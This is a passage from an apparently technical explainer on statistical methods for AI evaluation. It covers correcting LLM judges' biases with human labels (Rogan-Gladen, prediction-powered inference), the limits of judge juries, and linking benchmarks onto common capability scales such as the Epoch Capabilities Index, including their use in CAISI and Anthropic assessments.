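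But a judge's TPR and FPR can differ between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two systems. The table adds the TPR and FPR implied by their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
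| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

B looks 14 points less safe than A only because the judge more readily labels B's responses harmful. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate would not reveal this, even if the evaluator measured accuracy separately for each system.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite signs that this happens in practice. Other researchers found that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The same thing can happen when comparing methods of attack. Some methods add nonsense strings to the prompt, which may lead the model to give confused responses that judges wrongly count as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each method of attack.

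### New judges and reversed scales

Changing the judge can change these errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets of judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. No MiniMax release differed significantly in accuracy from the one before it. The best judge also varied by dataset.

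Two judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so an evaluator who replaces a judge should regrade some saved responses from every model with both the old judge and the new one. The more accurate judges in the study were less sensitive to answer order, but even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

A judge can also mark the same response differently when only the numbering of the rubric changes. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent", but kept the descriptions of each level. They then converted the marks back, so that a 1 on the reversed scale counted as a 5.

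Some disagreement is noise, so they also ran the original rubric twice. On SummEval, a set of summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same mark 90% of the time when it repeated the original task, but 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement by over two percentage points more than repeating the original rubric did in 30 of 35 cases.

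Reversing the scale didn't always shift every system's score equally, so it could affect comparisons. On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, two of the seven judges put a different system first when the scale was reversed. Averaging the marks from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but the improvements were small and each response had to be graded twice.

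### Correcting a judge with human labels

The formula for the judge's expected score can be turned round to estimate the true rate. If p is the share of responses that the judge counts as successes, then

a = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen* formula, published in 1978 for screening tests. The evaluator asks people to label a sample of responses, uses the labels to estimate the TPR and FPR, and applies the formula to the judge's score on all the responses. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A above and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B.

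The evaluator has to estimate the rates separately for each system. Combining the labels for A and B would give a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. With those rates, the formula estimates 38% for A and 62% for B, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

Another weakness is that the method divides errors in the estimated rates by TPR − FPR, so they grow when the judge is poor. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that this makes the method sensitive when there are few labels.

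*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labels differently. It has three steps:

1. The judge scores every response, and the evaluator takes the mean.
2. People score a random sample of the same responses, and the evaluator calculates the mean of the human score minus the judge's score.
3. The evaluator adds the two means together.

If the judge scores 10 points too high on average, the second mean will be about −10 and cancel the bias. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge scored too high. The method also works for marks out of ten, where there is no TPR or FPR.

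This method requires people to label a random sample. If they label only the responses that look suspicious, the judge's average error on those may differ from its average error on the rest. Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge's accuracy on the labelled responses would then overstate its accuracy on the others.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

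estimate = λ × judge's mean over all responses + mean of (human score − λ × judge's score) over the labelled sample.

With λ = 0, this is the mean of the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The judge's bias cancels for any fixed λ, so the evaluator can choose the value that gives the smallest variance. When the judge has scored a very large number of responses, nearly all the variance comes from the second term. It is smallest when λ × judge's score is the best straight-line prediction of the human score, up to a constant. The variance is then

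(1 − r²) × variance from the human labels alone,

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

Now suppose the judge has graded 10,000 responses from each system, and people have labelled 100 of each. On average, people find 4 more successes per 100 responses than the judge does for A, and 10 fewer for B. The table shows the difference each method would estimate on average, and its standard error.

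| Method | Estimated difference, B minus A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 points | 0.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 7.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0 | 9.3 points |
| PPI | 0 | 6.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weights | 0 | 5.6 points |

The judge alone gives a very precise but wrong estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to compare A and B directly. PPI++ uses the labels for both purposes. Its standard error is 5.6 points, which human labels alone would match with about 158 labels per system instead of 100.

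When both models answer the same questions, it is usually better to apply PPI to the difference between their scores on each question. People then have to label both models' answers to the same questions. The r in the formula becomes the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between individual scores. For example, if a judge can tell which questions are hard but not which answer is better, its individual scores would correlate highly with human scores, but it would be useless for comparing the models.

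### When agreement looks high

Judge scores can still need correction when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a short scale, testing raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. This is probably because a judge with little random noise agrees closely with people, but the low noise also makes any remaining bias look like a real difference.

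For the student essays discussed earlier, Arawjo corrected the six judges' scores with 30 randomly chosen human ratings per topic, and the false difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated this with 300 different random samples of human ratings, the difference was significant 5% of the time, about what chance alone would produce.

Correction can also reveal a difference that the judge's bias obscured. Arawjo built an artificial example in which new instructions improved a writing assistant by 1.5 points out of 25 but made its text shorter, and the judge was biased toward long text. In the raw scores, the new version was 0.08 points behind. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, it was an estimated 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

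### How many labels a judge can save

The number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge is

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of responses that people labelled and N the number that the judge scored. If N is very large, this is n / (1 − r²). A judge with r² = 0.5 can then at most double the value of each label.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan evaluations. Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of 200 human labels and expects r² to be 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human labels are enough. More judge scores can't reduce that below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). With an r² of 0.1, the minimum would be 180.

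Kim also suggests collecting more labels where the judge is less reliable. In one example, the judge grades 500 responses in each of two groups, with an r² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best plan takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels for the same precision, so the saving is modest.

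Adding more judge scores also stops helping quite early in practice. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) measured how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which is about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would give. Using only 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well.

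Arawjo suggests using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4, and says that one with r² below 0.2 isn't worth the trouble. These are rules of thumb, and the cost of human labels matters too. An r² of 0.4 might save a lot of money if each label takes a doctor an hour.

### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than about half. This seriously limits evaluators of the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

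A simple example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge also gives 900 correct verdicts, so each makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth (r²) is then 0.44, so each human label used with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 labels without them.

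More generally, if the model and the judge are both right with probability q, and q is above one half, the largest possible r² for a judge that does better than guessing is

(2q − 1) / (2q).

This quantity approaches one half as q approaches 1, so the value of a label approaches but never reaches double. At q = 0.7 the quantity is only 0.29, so a label is worth at most 1.4 times as much.

The limit doesn't apply if the judge has an advantage over the model. A judge with a reference answer, for example, may grade a solution correctly even if it couldn't have found the solution itself. The calculation above also matters little for very hard tests. If a model gets only 30% of the answers right, a judge that rejects every answer is right 70% of the time, so a useful judge will usually be more accurate than the model.

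Later work has looked for ways to get more from the same labels. Kim's example cuts the number of labels from 200 to 65, well over a factor of two, but it assumes an r² of 0.7, which a judge weaker than the model it grades could not reach on right-or-wrong grading. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in return for less variance. They estimate the true rate, TPR and FPR together, and restrict TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best rival method.

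A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, but it is the best result they report, not a typical one. The savings in the two real examples above were also below a factor of two. Using Divekar's judge was equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many labels, as was using Arawjo's six judges, whose scores made 30 ratings per topic equivalent to 47. Dorner and colleagues also found that savings in practice were smaller than their theoretical limit.

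### What nobody can correct without labels

Some evaluators try to remove a judge's bias without any human labels. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and seems to prefer long ones. The obvious approach is to include length in the model of its choices:

log-odds of preferring answer 1 = quality₁ − quality₂ + c × (length₁ − length₂) + position effect.

Here c measures the judge's bias towards length, which the evaluator hopes to estimate along with the quality of each answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the evaluator can't estimate c from the comparisons. If we add 0.5 × length to every answer's quality and subtract 0.5 from c, every predicted choice stays the same. The data are therefore identical whether the judge favours long answers or the long answers really are better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments,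 where collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c.

Statistical software will still produce an estimate if it is given a prior on c and the qualities. The usual prior in effect assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so the software treats any tendency for long answers to win as bias. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues made this assumption true by adding empty elaboration to answers at random. The correction then helped five cheap judges find the best five of 30 answers, raising the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the strongest judges, which had little bias to correct.

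When longer answers really are better, the same correction for length removes real quality differences from the scores. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar.

Position bias is easier to correct because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. The quality of the answers doesn't change, so a consistent preference for the first position must come from the judge. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length by writing short and long versions of the same content. This lets the evaluator estimate c without human labels if the rewriting doesn't change quality.

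If rewriting isn't practical, a few trusted labels can show whether the correction helps. With at least 10 labelled answers, the researchers' test never accepted a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But the trials weren't all independent, and they conclude only that the true error rate is at most 6%.

### Why more judges add little

Using several judges seems like another way to avoid human labels. If their errors were independent, averaging five judges would reduce the variance of the error to a fifth. But if every pair of judges' errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

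[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] × variance of one judge's error,

where K is the number of judges. With ρ = 0.7, five judges reduce the variance by only 24%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 30%. A bias that all the judges share doesn't shrink at all.

Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated votes from a single MiniMax judge on LLMBar, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. For the smallest Qwen3 model, taking the majority of one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. These small gains are weak evidence that correlation limits the benefit of extra votes, because a judge that is wrong more than half the time would get worse with independent votes. Their predictions of jury accuracy on LLMBar are more convincing evidence. These were typically off by about 8 points when they assumed independent votes, and by less than 1 point when they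 allowed for the correlation.

Judges from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no explanation. The language models usually repeated the decision models' most confident mistakes, although Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail in different places. On seven sets of graded ratings, 96% of the language models' verdicts on the most confident mistakes of one decision model, Jev, repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The figures for the other decision model were 86.5% and 48%.

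On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by learners of English, the average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. An evaluator who treated agreement among judges as a sign of accuracy would therefore be too confident. No jury did significantly better than the best single judge in any of the tests.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be problems with the labels. Among responses that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. Collecting several human ratings per response would help show whether the judges share a bias or the rubric is unclear.

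## Linking benchmarks through the models they share

When two benchmarks have different questions, they can be linked only through models scored on both. The best-known scale built this way is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

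### One curve for each benchmark

Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability passes that level.

The equation comes from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. IRT normally predicts individual answers. Ho and colleagues predict average scores instead, because nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks.

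Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but different slopes.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

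Taking the log-odds of the score turns the curve into a straight line, slope × (capability − difficulty). If we write this down for two benchmarks and eliminate capability, we get

log-odds on benchmark 2 = (slope₂ / slope₁) × log-odds on benchmark 1 + slope₂ × (difficulty₁ − difficulty₂).

This is a linear link like those in earlier sections, but on log-odds. The ratio of the slopes is the scale factor, and the difference in difficulty determines the offset. In percentage points, the conversion rate changes along the curve. Going from 98% to 99% takes far more capability than going from 50% to 51%, because the same small gain in capability raises the score about 13 times as much at 50% as at 98%.

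### Fixing the origin and the unit

Ho and colleagues fit the model by choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone can't determine these numbers. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every slope and halve every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore give one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0, which sets the scale's origin, and a slope of 1, which sets its unit. This leaves 253 unknowns to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

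Epoch AI now constrains the index's difficulties to add up to zero and its slopes to multiply to one, then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Those two models therefore have no uncertainty on this scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values on the index are meaningful only for comparing models. It also warns that a model's value can change when Epoch AI adds data on other models, because the fit estimates everything jointly.

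### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose model A has taken only an old benchmark and model B only a new one. Model C has taken both.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | |
| C | 90% | 30% |
| B | | 50% |

On the old benchmark, A's log-odds are 1.39 and C's are 2.20. On the new one, C's are −0.85 and B's are 0. If both slopes are 1, C is 0.81 units more capable than A and B is 0.85 units more capable than C, so B leads A by 1.66 units. We would then expect A to score about 16% on the new benchmark.

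The chain makes the comparison somewhat less precise. If each benchmark has 500 questions and the errors are independent, B's lead has a standard error of about 0.23 units, compared with about 0.15 if A had taken the new benchmark too.

The bigger problem is that we can't estimate the slopes from C's two scores alone. If the new benchmark's slope were 2, B's lead over C would halve and its lead over A would be only 1.23 units. As with the marks out of ten, we need other shared models to estimate the scale factor. Suppose model D scores 70% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one. C then leads D by 1.35 in log-odds on both, so the slopes are equal. But a change of a few points in a very low score can noticeably affect the result. If D scores 5% on the new benchmark instead of 10%, the estimated slope rises to 1.55 and B's lead over A falls to 1.36 units.

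The calculation also assumes that C is equally capable on both benchmarks. If C is 0.5 units more capable on the new one, the estimate of B's lead over A will be 0.5 units too small, however many questions the benchmarks contain. If the benchmarks shared ten models, and each model's ability differed independently by about this much, the error would typically be about a third as large. Ho and colleagues keep only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which gives the benchmarks more models in common.

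### What the common scale adds

A common scale lets evaluators compare models after a benchmark is saturated. By the curve above, models at 165 and 170 on the index should score 98.4% and 99.4% on ARC-AGI, a difference too small to detect reliably with a few hundred questions. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 167.5, they would score 37% and 63%. If enough models have taken both benchmarks, evaluators can use the easier one to place older models and the harder one to place newer models on the same scale.

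Ho and colleagues used the scale to measure progress from 2023 onwards. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Refitting the statistical model on 100 random selections of the benchmarks gave a median rate of 0.54, with 95% of the rates between 0.43 and 0.64. Including the few scores from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42, so the rate seems to depend on the period as well as on the benchmarks.

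They also compared their scale with METR's time horizons, which measure task length by how long people take. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on data from only about ten models.

On this line, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, so a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months. The close fit is encouraging because METR's tasks weren't part of the data. However, both measures rose steadily over the same years, which alone would make them strongly correlated. A harder test would be whether the scale predicts which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

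A high position on the scale doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Where the scale can go wrong

The fitted curves predict individual scores only roughly, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points based on the mean squared error that Ho and colleagues report. That is far more than the 4.4 points of link error that a comparison on 500 unpaired questions could tolerate in the earlier example. Filling in a missing score from the index is therefore risky when an evaluator wants to know how far apart A and B are on one particular benchmark. These errors partly cancel when many benchmarks contribute to one estimate, so the index is better suited to measuring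 large differences in general capability.

The shape of the curve is an assumption too. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. But the two shapes convert scores to capability differently near the ends of the scale. On the straight line, one more point means the same gain in capability at 98% as at 50%, while on the S-shaped curve it means a larger gain at 98%.

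Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but takes other scores from outside sources that may use different harnesses for different models. Where a model has several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a harness that raises a score by 5 points near the middle of the curve adds about 0.2 units of estimated capability, or more than four months of progress at the rate above. The effect on the model's overall estimate is usually smaller, because the average model has about seven scores.

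Developers may also report only their best results, or train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from ones they hadn't. The estimates averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that any such effect was modest on average, though it could have been large for a few models.

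New and very hard benchmarks are difficult to place. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark. The log-odds of that score are −3.9, so the benchmark's difficulty could be 3.9 units above the model's ability with a slope of 1, or 1.95 units above it with a slope of 2. We can't tell which is right until some models reach the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

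Because the fit uses benchmark averages, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give the same questions about twice as much weight. Lin and Lin found the same problem with duplicate benchmarks in ordinary averages.

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index, which uses 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. It also gives each benchmark its own noise level and reports a 90% interval for each model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new approach gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. But the intervals still depend on the assumption that each model has a single capability.

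### One capability or several

Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions to that assumption. On SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different skills.

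Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data in a piece published by Epoch AI in 2025 and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because models at one end of it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

This can change which model looks best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI also fits separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who used the overall index to choose between them for programming would pick the model that scored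 lower on software engineering.

A multidimensional version of IRT gives each model several skills and lets each benchmark weight them differently:

score = σ(weight₁ × skill₁ + weight₂ × skill₂ + … − difficulty).

This can describe a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision, but it has many more unknowns and so needs more data. A 2026 extension of the index uses four skills, which correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single capability did.

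However, only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and each model or group of people had about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Repeated fits produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older and smaller models differently. No leading model had scores on the tests that best define the fourth skill, so the estimates of that skill for recent models came mainly from the added assumptions.

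Hardy and colleagues' analysis of individual answers, described earlier, also favoured more than one factor. A single capability is therefore best understood as a summary that works well when models differ greatly, but less well when two leading models have different strengths.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used a similar method to compare American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) concluded in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

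CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fitted its long-run trend to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Unlike Ho and colleagues, it worked with individual tasks, using the simplest form of IRT:

chance of success = σ(capability − difficulty of the task).

Each task has its own difficulty, but all tasks share the same slope. CAISI weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. It then rescaled the capabilities so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

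| Model | Capability, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

On this scale, if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 similar in capability to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

When every task has the same slope and every model attempts every task, this method ranks the models in the same order as their weighted average scores. IRT is still useful because it can handle missing results and puts the gaps between models on a consistent scale. If the slopes differ between questions, the ranking can change too. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can then get different capability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong. The paper argues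 that adopting IRT therefore also means adopting a different theory of what capability is.

The eight-month figure warrants caution for several reasons. DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (all three in mathematics and one in science), although some of these leads were small. Opus 4.6's overall advantage comes largely from cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, which have only one benchmark each. Using CAISI's published scores and weighting the domains equally, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7% and DeepSeek V4 63.1%. Without those two domains, the averages are 81.6% and 79.1%, and the gap falls from 7.7 points to 2.4. CAISI also used IRT to estimate DeepSeek V4's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks.

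The choice of benchmarks matters more than the published intervals suggest. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier. CAISI's figure is more credible in one respect, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. CAISI also used two sets of tasks that developers were unlikely to have trained on, but outsiders can't easily repeat those tests.

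A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models were improving. If progress had been twice as fast, the same capability gap would have equaled about half as many months. CAISI used IRT again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so these choices affect more than one report.

### Many questions and few models

IRT was designed for exams that thousands of people take, but AI evaluators often have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. With so many questions, they can estimate each model's overall score precisely, but they must estimate each question's difficulty, and perhaps its slope, from a few dozen right or wrong answers.

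Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on the questions and models in six widely used benchmarks. Because they had chosen the true capabilities, they could check whether four common methods of fitting IRT recovered them.

The older methods could require too much computation to be practical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell-shaped distribution. Capabilities often don't follow one. For example, a leaderboard may contain a cluster of small open models and another of leading commercial ones, with few in between.

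These results apply most directly to methods that estimate parameters for individual questions. CAISI reduces the problem by estimating only a difficulty for each task, not a slope. Ho and colleagues avoid much of it by using averages, since they estimate two parameters for each benchmark from about 35 scores. But some benchmarks have far fewer scores, and the slope will still be poorly estimated for a benchmark that only a handful of similar models have taken.

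### Use in safety assessments

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to help decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. One threshold in its policy concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, so Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an AECI built from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

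Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of its leading models over time and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates separated the two periods. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It said the people who made the main advances had confirmed doing so without significant help from AI. It also argued that the measurement showed the effect of earlier models on research, not of Mythos Preview. The index could show that progress had sped up but not why, so the decision depended on other evidence, some of which Anthropic did not publish.

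Even the speed-up is uncertain. Measuring it is harder than ranking models because a unit of capability must mean the same thing on old and new benchmarks. If the fit underestimated the slopes of the newest benchmarks by 20%, gains measured on them would look 25% larger than they were. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. In their real data, the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95 after April 2024, just below the doubling they had set as their criterion.

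Anthropic acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score. It also acknowledged that few models and benchmarks connected its internal results with the public ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. This probably matters less for the trend among Anthropic's own models, if they were tested on many of the same internal benchmarks.

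The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread between such refits is only half what it would be if each used a fresh set of similar benchmarks.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00). The interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, which would make sense if there were still too few very hard benchmarks. Anthropic said the model was above the long-run trend but in line with progress since Mythos Preview, and treated this as evidence against a further acceleration.

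The index was one of two measures of acceleration in that assessment, alongside a set of internal measures that Anthropic mostly kept confidential. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. As such tests saturate, developers may rely more on indices like this one, even though the shortage of hard tests also makes the indices less precise.

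## Testing whether a benchmark link holds for every model

The common scales in the previous section use one curve per benchmark for every model. But a benchmark may suit one developer's models better than another's, for example because its questions resemble the first developer's training data. A single curve is then wrong for both developers' models, even if it fits well on average.

Suppose six models from two families (groups of related models) have taken an old benchmark and a new one.

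| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 50%, 60%, 70% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Family 2 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 54%, 64%, 74% |

Within each family, a one-point difference on the old benchmark corresponds to exactly one point on the new one. The new benchmark is 10 points harder for family 1 and 16 points harder for family 2. A straight line through all six models fits closely, with a slope of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.98, but it predicts 57% on the new benchmark for any model that scored 70% on the old one. The two models with that score actually got 60% and 54%, so the link misses a 6-point difference, which is more than the 4.4 points of link error that a comparison on 500 unpaired items could tolerate in the earlier example. Adding questions, or more models from the same two families, would not reduce the error.

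### What educational testers require of a link

Dorans, in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, gives five requirements for *equating*, the strictest kind of link:

- Both tests measure the same thing.
- They are equally reliable.
- Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
- Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The link is the same whichever group of test-takers it comes from.

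Testers call the last requirement *population invariance*. For AI benchmarks, it means a link calculated from one developer's models should match one calculated from another's.

Weaker kinds of link meet only some of these requirements.

| Kind of link | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Scores that users can treat as interchangeable | Two versions of the SAT, a US college admissions test |
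| Calibration | A common scale for tests of the same thing that differ in reliability or difficulty | A short and a long form of a questionnaire |
| Concordance | Matching score levels on tests with similar but not identical content | The SAT and its rival, the ACT |
| Prediction | The best guess of one score from another | A regression of one test on another |

A concordance uses the same calculations as equating, but the result depends more on who took the tests. A link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is at best a concordance, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options.

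Equating two tests is different from predicting one score from the other, though people often confuse them. *Module 36 Scaling II* (2025) quotes a textbook that describes linear equating as a regression of one test form on the other. The difference shows in two mathematics tests that 596 pupils in Virginia took when the state changed its testing programme. The National Research Council gives the correlation between the tests as 0.81. Linear equating matches a score one standard deviation above average on the old test with a score one standard deviation above average on the new test. Regression predicts a new score only 0.81 standard deviations above average, and using that score to predict the old one gives 0.66 instead of the original 1.

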